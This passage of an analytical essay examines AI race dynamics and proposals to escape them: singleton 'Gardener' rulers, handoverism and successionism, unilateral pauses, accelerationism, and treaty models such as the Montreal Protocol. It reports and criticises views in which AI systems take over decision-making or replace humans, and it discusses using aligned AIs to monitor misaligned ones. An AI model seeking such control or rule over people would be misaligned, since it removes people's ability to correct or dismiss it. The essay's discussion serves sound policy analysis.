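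He accepts some central control, such as regulating nuclear weapons and banning home-made bioweapons, and would apply the same logic to AI if it fits. He also says that accepting power if it came legitimately is very different from trying to become a dictator, and Alexander only said that he wouldn't turn the job down. In a race, though, nobody is offered that power. Somebody would have to build the Gardener while rivals built their own, and each would know that the winner could rule forever. Developers who might have held back if they trusted one another have much less reason to do so when losing is permanent. The prospect of a Gardener may therefore intensify the race it is supposed to end.

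*Solipsistic Superintelligence Is Unlikely to Be Cooperative* (2026) adds that a single optimiser is a single point of failure. The usual reply is that several powerful AIs could race, collude against people or deadlock. If each AI has a 10% chance of turning out badly, one Gardener carries a 10% chance of permanent disaster. With ten equally powerful AIs whose faults are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is bad, and if one bad system can destroy everybody, ten are far more dangerous than one. But if the good systems can restrain up to five bad ones, the chance of disaster falls to about 1 in 7,000. So the case for having many AIs depends on whether defence is easier than attack. It also depends on the faults being independent, which is doubtful when the companies train their models in similar ways.

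### Handing over on purpose

Alexander still likes the idea of an AI ruler. In *Against Against Handover*, published on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2026, he separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Michael Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at our expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible because he treats government as a service that AI might provide better than people.

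He describes five versions, which he names Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last version, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

The science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anybody could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. Consent is also a weak point in the comparison with a service. Customers can leave a bad provider and voters can dismiss a bad government, so neither has to judge perfectly the first time. A permanent handover would remove that protection. A reversible one would keep it, but a ruler whom people can dismiss still has rivals, unlike the Gardener of 2014.

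Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside the labs. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks and was going by conversations, so the figure is a rough impression. One lab employee told her that he didn't prefer handover but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

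Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further than Teslo and denies that humans have a single will for an AI to serve. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Zhou says that nobody has such a volition, because each person and each society is a coalition of conflicting wishes. Zhou concludes that a permanent peace means permanent losers, who are right to reject it.

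This is a strong objection to an AI that arranges everything. It has less force against an AI that only prevents wars and stops people from building weapons that could kill everyone, because people with conflicting values can agree on those goals. Competition also produces permanent losers, such as the artistic rats in Alexander's island example.

The heads of the labs say they do not want a handover. On 25 November, Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Amanda Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported Amodei's reply that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that neither efficiency nor security justified giving up self-determination. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*,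 finds support for handover in Amodei's essays, and more explicit support in the statements of other Anthropic leaders.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but objects that the labs have no alternative. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested one, in which people use aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep any misaligned system too weak to endanger the world. That is the favourable case in the arithmetic above, but it requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz opposes handover, but concedes that the only less doomed plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence at all. He thinks every other plan he has seen either involves something worse or would fall apart.

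### Should a careful company stop alone?

Alexander opposes making a unilateral stop the main strategy, although stopping is the obvious first step if not building advanced AI is the best alternative. The "SURA" in his *Against SURA* stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries that understand the danger should stop work on advanced AI whether or not anyone else does.

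Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, describes the two plans behind the argument. Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander supports and considers the best outcome, though he doubts it will happen. Under Plan C, the fallback, companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause among themselves, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander objects to SURA because it sacrifices this fallback. If the careful companies stop and their careful employees quit, careless companies will be ahead when AI is about to become dangerous.

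The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, agrees. Precautions cost money and time, he argues, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

Whether Alexander is right depends heavily on how likely Plan C is to succeed. Suppose that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival, while Plan C would give it 50%. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. If a campaign for unilateral stopping doubled the chance of a global pause, it would still do net harm if it cut Plan C's chance of success below 45%. But if Plan C's chance were only 10%, the same campaign would break even if it cut that chance to zero. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless under racing conditions therefore have good reason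 to favour SURA, while those who think alignment is merely difficult have good reason to worry about SURA.

The campaign's effects are also disputed. Alexander thinks SURA might damage even the chances of a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable versions would probably help both plans, because public resignations raise the alarm and progress at the leading labs leaves less time for safety work. But he grants Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A may well fail and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C.

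In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander chose to attack the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A lab could stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose some, but not all, of its lead. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise a pause on condition that others join. Such a promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do.

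Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he recalls that Alexander used to urge people to win by methods that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin argues that Plan C is the second kind, because any company or country that believes itself to be good can follow it. He considers it functionally the same as the openly nationalistic version, in which America races to dominate everyone else.

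Alexander replied that he would prefer a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies, but that the better side isn't obliged to surrender if neither happens. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil. Ben Pace quotes this reply at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) and offers a different comparison. In his scenario, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would surely arrest the militia too.

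Pace's example captures a danger that Alexander's leaves out, because a careful AI lab may be building a weapon that might kill both sides by accident, and a Ukrainian soldier is not. But Mexico has a government that can arrest people, and the problem with the AI race is that no such authority exists over all the competitors. Where governments can stop everybody, Pace is right that the better militia deserves no special treatment. Alexander's comparison fits the case where governments have tried to stop everybody and failed, and he and his critics disagree about how soon to assume that governments will fail.

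### Land and Gnon

Unlike everyone else in these disputes, the British philosopher Nick Land doesn't want human values to win. He and other reactionary bloggers wrote of Gnon, the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God". Gnon stands for whatever punishes people who ignore how the world works, whether or not there is a god behind it. Alexander treats Gnon and Moloch as much the same thing, but Land sides with it.

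Land argues in *Against Orthogonality* (2013) that it is a mistake to imagine a superintelligence tied to an arbitrary goal. He says the goals people now value for their own sake began as means to survival. He expects an intelligence that uses its abilities to improve itself to outcompete one that has to serve something else, so competition will select for intelligence that serves nothing beyond itself. He sees capitalism as part of the same process, because capital people reinvest in better machines grows faster than capital they spend on comforts. On this view, a Gardener would restrain intelligence for the sake of one species' tastes, and would probably fail.

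Land's prediction is close to Alexander's. Both think that competition will eventually remove any concern other than winning, because such concerns are a handicap. Carlsmith doubts that goodness is so uncompetitive, and his doubts apply to both predictions. An AI that wanted to protect people would also have reasons to improve itself, since greater ability would help it protect them. Land's argument requires loyalty to people to be a serious handicap, and he hasn't shown that it is.

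Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome the result. Carlsmith asks whether a worshipper of strength would still cheer if the strong put people in prison camps, or if the winner were a grey goo that only copied itself. Land can answer that human disgust has no authority over the universe, but his own preference for intelligence has none either. Carlsmith, who doesn't claim to know Land's work deeply, thinks some of it is better read as nihilism, and a consistent nihilist has no reason to take Moloch's side either.

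A few people in Silicon Valley have reached a similar conclusion through a gentler argument. In her essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo discusses, Ginevra Davis proposes that creating our successors may be humanity's purpose, and calls humans "an intermediary step". This view is successionism, which Alexander and almost everyone else in AI safety reject.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, borrows some of Land's vocabulary, but its proponents usually promise that people will like the result. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, started the movement in 2022 with a pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord. Their *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets* recommends going along with what they see as a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use ever more energy. They profess no particular loyalty to biological life, a position close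 to Land's. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is much friendlier to people. Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine works for us.

The best case for this view, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that no planner knows enough to choose the right path for a new technology, whereas many competing companies can try different paths and drop the ones that fail. A world ruler's mistake would harm everybody rather than just one company's customers. Powerful AI in many hands also makes it harder for any one government or company to become a tyrant. Supporters can point to two centuries in which competition and new technology made ordinary people far richer, while centrally planned economies fell behind.

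Events since then have given accelerationists some encouragement. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, pointed out that the leading models were clustering at similar levels and overtaking one another, whereas pessimists had expected one to pull far ahead. Later that year Mechanize, which sponsored Decker's post, published *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. It argues that people can do little to steer technology because those who adopt useful inventions outcompete those who refuse them. It concludes that the full automation of work is inevitable, and it predicts great abundance as a result. The argument about competition is similar to Alexander's. Mechanize has a financial interest in automation because it sells training environments to AI developers.

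The thermodynamic argument is the weakest part of e/acc. Verdon describes life as a fire that seeks out free energy and turns it into heat, and treats this as a guide to what we should do. Carlsmith replies that if the aim is to side with whatever wins in the end, that will be empty space and random noise, which will come about without our help.

He also thinks accelerationists blur two claims. One is that strength is good wherever it leads, which is Land's view in its extreme form. The other is that strength will in fact lead somewhere good. He suggests that most accelerationists, if asked what they would say had the Nazis been strong, would answer that the Nazis wouldn't be strong. That answer is a prediction, and it has some historical support, since free societies outlasted fascism and Soviet communism.

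Part of the reason, however, was that modern states and firms needed educated people who were willing to work and fight for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could remove this need. The prosperity of the last two centuries is therefore good evidence about economies that run on people, but much weaker evidence about one that could run without them. Parekh, who rejects handover, expects billions of AIs working for eight billion humans. Those humans would have to own the AIs or control them in some other way, and nobody would have a competitive reason to let them in an economy that no longer needs people.

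## Changing the rules of competition: Boeree, Schmachtenberger and Game B

Accelerationists want competition to run freely and Alexander's Gardener would end it, but a third group would keep it and change what it rewards. Liv Boeree, a British former professional poker player with a degree in astrophysics, is probably the best known of this group. After reading Alexander's essay, she began making films about it in which she dresses up as Moloch. In *Who Is Moloch?*, Non-Zero-Sum James (2026) credits her with popularising the idea through two of these films, *The Beauty Wars* and *The Media Wars*.

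In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Boeree says that competition is healthy when it rewards players for doing what is good for everybody. She thinks the Olympics mostly meet this standard but social media platforms don't, because they compete for hours of people's attention whether or not people are later glad they gave it.

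### Beauty filters and AI labs

Boeree's best-known example comes from her own Instagram account, where she noticed that her photos got more likes when she used a filter that subtly reshaped her face. Likes bring followers, so anyone building a career as an influencer has a reason to use the filters. But once she had seen the filtered version of a photo she loved, she no longer liked the original, and her followers were comparing themselves with a face that didn't exist. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she says other influencers told her the filters made them feel terrible too. They would all have been better off without the filters, but there were too many of them to agree to stop.

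Suspicion alone can keep such a trap going. Boeree gives the example of a runner who thinks each of her 30 opponents has a 5% chance of doping. If the chances are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one is cheating, so an honest runner can talk herself into doping even though nearly everyone is clean.

Boeree eventually took a public stand against the filters and gained followers by doing so. She concludes that some traps are weaker than others. Refusing the filters makes an influencer stand out only while most others use them, so not every influencer could have gained this way. Still, part of her audience evidently wanted the honesty that competition was supposed to eliminate.

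Boeree sees two ways out of a trap. Someone can redesign the rules so that the incentives no longer produce the bad outcome, or enough of the players can recognise what they are doing and accept a short-term loss. She told Greenberg that for a problem as large as the media, both seemed "equally impossible, frankly". She is more definite that a solution needs heavy penalties for cheating, good information about who is cheating, and some way to coordinate. She calls regulation "our best mechanism thus far" for industries whose profits conflict with the public good.

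In October 2023 Boeree applied these ideas to AI in a TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. Without naming him, she quoted Microsoft's Satya Nadella as wanting people to know that his company had made Google "dance". In Topol's interview *Liv Boeree*, she says the remark reminded her of herself as a young poker player. She thinks a killer instinct is useful at a card table, where everyone has chosen to play and the game does little harm to outsiders, but alarming in someone building a technology that might escape control. She adds that even perfectly enlightened executives would face the same competitive pressure.

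Boeree's talk asked AI leaders to compete over safety instead. A researcher on cooperative AI, replying to her post *ted talk on moloch and ai*, objected that willing leaders might lose their jobs, and that reducing the disadvantages of restraint matters more. Events since then support the objection. Boeree gave some credit to OpenAI for promising a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, and to Anthropic for its safety policy, but warned that these were only words so far. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up for that research, and in February 2026, as described earlier, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone.

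Boeree's podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, is named after a god she invented as an improvement on Moloch. Win-Win loves to compete but knows when to cooperate. Boeree calls this god her "hand-wavy solution". Her guests have sometimes tried something more practical. In an April 2026 episode, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed whether governments or markets should control AI. They used an "anti-debate" format, which includes making the best case for the other side and then looking for a synthesis.

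A guest on the Center for Humane Technology's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026) goes further and argues that people learned to think in terms of game theory and can unlearn it. Changing people's expectations could resolve a trust dilemma, but not a situation where a company gains by racing even when it trusts its rival to hold back.

Tom Cozens also made a short film about the AI race, which he discussed in *Visualizing Moloch*, a September 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute.

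### Schmachtenberger's metacrisis

Daniel Schmachtenberger applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. In ServiceSpace's *Multi-polar Traps*, a dialogue with Nate Hagens, he begins with China's conquest of Tibet and settlers' conquest of Native American land. The conquerors won because they had more force and economic output, and nobody first asked which society was better. Winning therefore does not show that a way of life is good, or even that it can last.

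He then imagines two tribes that share a forest. If one leaves the trees standing, the other cuts them down and uses the wealth to win the next war, so the forest is lost anyway. To stay ahead, each tribe therefore cuts down trees faster than it needs to. In Alexander's fish farm example, the loser only loses money, but here restraint also gives a rival the means to attack.

Schmachtenberger then turns to technology. Tribes with axes can ruin a valley, whereas industrial states can change the climate or fight a nuclear war. As tools become more powerful and cheaper, more people can do damage on that scale. He concludes that win-lose rivalry, which earlier societies survived, becomes self-destructive when technology keeps multiplying its effects.

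He calls this kind of underlying dynamic a generator function, because it keeps producing new dangers. Another generator function is an economy that turns natural resources into waste faster than nature can replace them. If climate change, arms races and engineered diseases share such causes, solving them one at a time leaves the causes in place. He and others use the term metacrisis for this set of problems with shared causes.

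He foresees two bad outcomes, catastrophe and the oppressive control that governments might impose to prevent it. Stopping anyone from making a deadly virus, for example, could require watching everyone. He calls these outcomes attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into, and is looking for a "third attractor" that avoids both. Boeree likewise asks how to avoid both tyranny and "self-terminating chaos".

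Schmachtenberger thinks AI speeds up the process because it helps with nearly any goal. The same system can help one company find oil and another keep teenagers on their phones, and anything those goals leave out suffers more. AI also makes both bad outcomes easier to reach, by making weapons easier to design and surveillance cheaper. *Development in Progress* (2024), a paper from the Consilience Project, which he co-founded, argues that people overestimate progress because they leave out its harms to others.

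One objection is that people have dealt with several such problems, including cigarettes and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer, without transforming civilisation. Schmachtenberger acknowledges these examples but replies that each belonged to one part of the economy. Every industry and army needs energy, so everyone with power has a reason to resist giving up fossil fuels.

That is a good explanation of why climate change has been so much harder to deal with, but it overstates how much rivalry hinders a solution. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, partly because companies and governments competed to dominate the industry. Emissions have not yet fallen fast enough, but countries can now gain an advantage over their rivals by making clean energy.

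His remedy is much less clear than his diagnosis. He says states solve most traps inside their borders through law and, ultimately, force. For example, a logger who cuts down trees in a national park goes to jail. No equivalent exists between states, and he does not want a world government because he doubts that anyone could keep so much power from becoming corrupt. He wants global governance instead, which he says could be "a decentralized process". But if force makes the rules work inside a country, he needs to explain what would make them work between countries. Global rules that no state could defy would count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, and it would again be difficult to keep that singleton accountable.

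### Game B

The Game B movement proposes starting with small communities instead of global rules. Its founders in the early 2010s included Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur. They call the present system "Game A". In an October 2025 episode of *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, Rutt argues that Game A follows a single signal, the return that money makes on money, and that this is eroding both people's control over their own lives and the planet's stability.

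Game B would consist of self-governing local communities, which Rutt calls membranes, that cooperate with one another and value more than money. Like a cell's membrane, a community's boundary would let some things in and keep others out. Game B's advocates expect people who trust each other to share ideas more freely, waste less and solve problems faster than employees in Game A, who hide information from one another and compete for status. They expect others to join because life inside would be better.

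This is a reasonable account of how a community could prosper by cooperating internally. It doesn't explain why the community would stop harming outsiders, or how it would cope with harm from them. On Alexander's lake, a pact to filter pays only if more than 300 farms join, so 150 farmers who trusted one another completely would still be better off without filters. Communities could join together to reach the necessary size, as Game B's supporters hope, but outsiders would still earn more than members.

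The Hutterites, whose large families Hanson mentioned, show what such communities can do. They hold property in common, their colonies usually split when they reach around 150 people, and they have grown for generations alongside ordinary capitalism. Cooperation had made them economically successful, but as pacifists they still needed a state that would leave them alone. When the United States conscripted and mistreated their young men in the First World War, most of the colonies moved to Canada.

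Game B has produced far less than the Hutterites. The original group broke up after a few years, and the idea revived in the late 2010s as a loose network with a wiki, a Facebook group and podcasts. It has not yet produced a community large or old enough to show that it can outcompete the society around it. Boeree, a sympathetic observer, told Greenberg that she had heard people connect Game B with technologies for collective problem-solving, but could say little beyond that. Its supporters can reply that nobody designed capitalism in advance either, and that small experiments are the right way to find out what works. That is fair, but AI may not leave time for many experiments.

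### A Swiss pasture and the ozone layer

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided better evidence that groups can escape traps without a ruler. She won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for studying how people manage shared resources. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) includes the case of Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers have shared mountain pastures for centuries. Each farmer would gain by grazing extra cows, but if they all did, they would ruin the grass.

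In 1517 the villagers adopted a rule that nobody could send more cows to the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Winter feed came from a family's own land, so neighbours could easily check each family's limit. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to look for cheats. Newcomers who bought land in the village did not automatically gain grazing rights.

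Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have similar features. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Users could help change the rules, and the people monitoring them were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users could settle disputes cheaply, and governments respected their right to organise. Larger systems had several levels, with small groups inside bigger ones.

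She also described communities that failed, and her cases each involved at most about 15,000 people within a single country. Villages like Törbel had a state above them, even if it seldom intervened. Her findings are therefore strong evidence that communities can protect a shared resource without an outside ruler, but weaker evidence that rival states can manage without one.

The Montreal Protocol is the better test for states. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, used in refrigerators and aerosols, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the treaty in 1987 and have tightened it several times. Every UN member has since joined, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. A UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer to recover by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

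No world government enforced the treaty. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions changed the game. In the prisoner's dilemma table used earlier for AI developers, a country that does not restrain while the other does earns 4 instead of 3. If losing trade lowers that payoff by 2, the country earns only 2 and does better to restrain. When nobody else has joined, there is no trade to lose, so staying out is still the better choice. The sanction therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. To reduce the risk of joining first, the treaty took effect only once states responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

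It has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists announced that air samples showed emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although nobody had reported any cheating. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

Boeree also cites the fall in the number of nuclear weapons, from about 60,000 to about 12,000, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. These are weaker precedents because the nuclear states kept enough weapons to destroy one another, and Antarctica had little that anyone could profitably take at the time.

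### What an AI agreement would need

| What helps | Törbel | Montreal Protocol | Limits on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key players | One village | A few large CFC producers | A few leading labs, mostly in two countries |
| Visible cheating | Neighbours can count cows | Air samples reveal the gases | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| A cost to outsiders | No grazing rights | Lost trade | Lost access to chips, though China makes its own |
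| Affordable restraint | Farmers keep a healthy pasture | Industry found substitutes | Nothing safer offers the same profits or military power |
| Time to correct a breach | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

The last two rows are the most worrying, because better rules cannot easily supply what is missing.

When a country secretly made CFCs, it slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but a lab that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage or cause a disaster before anyone could respond. An AI agreement would therefore need to catch cheating earlier and more reliably than the Montreal Protocol does.

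Some of the tools exist in early form. Kristian Rönn, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), is developing technology to monitor where export-controlled AI chips are. But a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. Boeree hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will help, since they let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related methods to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without exposing its design. A lab might prove that it had kept to a limit without publishing its methods, if engineers could make this work at the scale of its training runs.

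AI might make agreements easier to reach. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people and institutions think no faster. At ten times the speed, the thirteen years between the warning about CFCs and the treaty would shrink to about sixteen months. They therefore recommend building AI tools for deal-making and collective decisions now, so that people are already using them when progress speeds up. They also argue that some agreements, such as those to share power after advanced AI arrives, are feasible only before it arrives. Rivals who don't yet know which of them will win have more reason to promise the loser a share.

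David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that global coordination around the safe use of AI is "no longer plausible". He hopes instead that aligned AI systems will recognise shared ideas of what is good and form defensive coalitions. But people would have to trust those systems even more than they would trust a treaty inspector.

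A more modest use of the same abilities could be an AI inspector that reads a lab's confidential records and reports only whether the lab has broken a limit. Each side would need to believe the other had not tampered with it, and would probably accept it only once AI was reliable enough for the job. By then, the systems they wanted to limit might already be in use.
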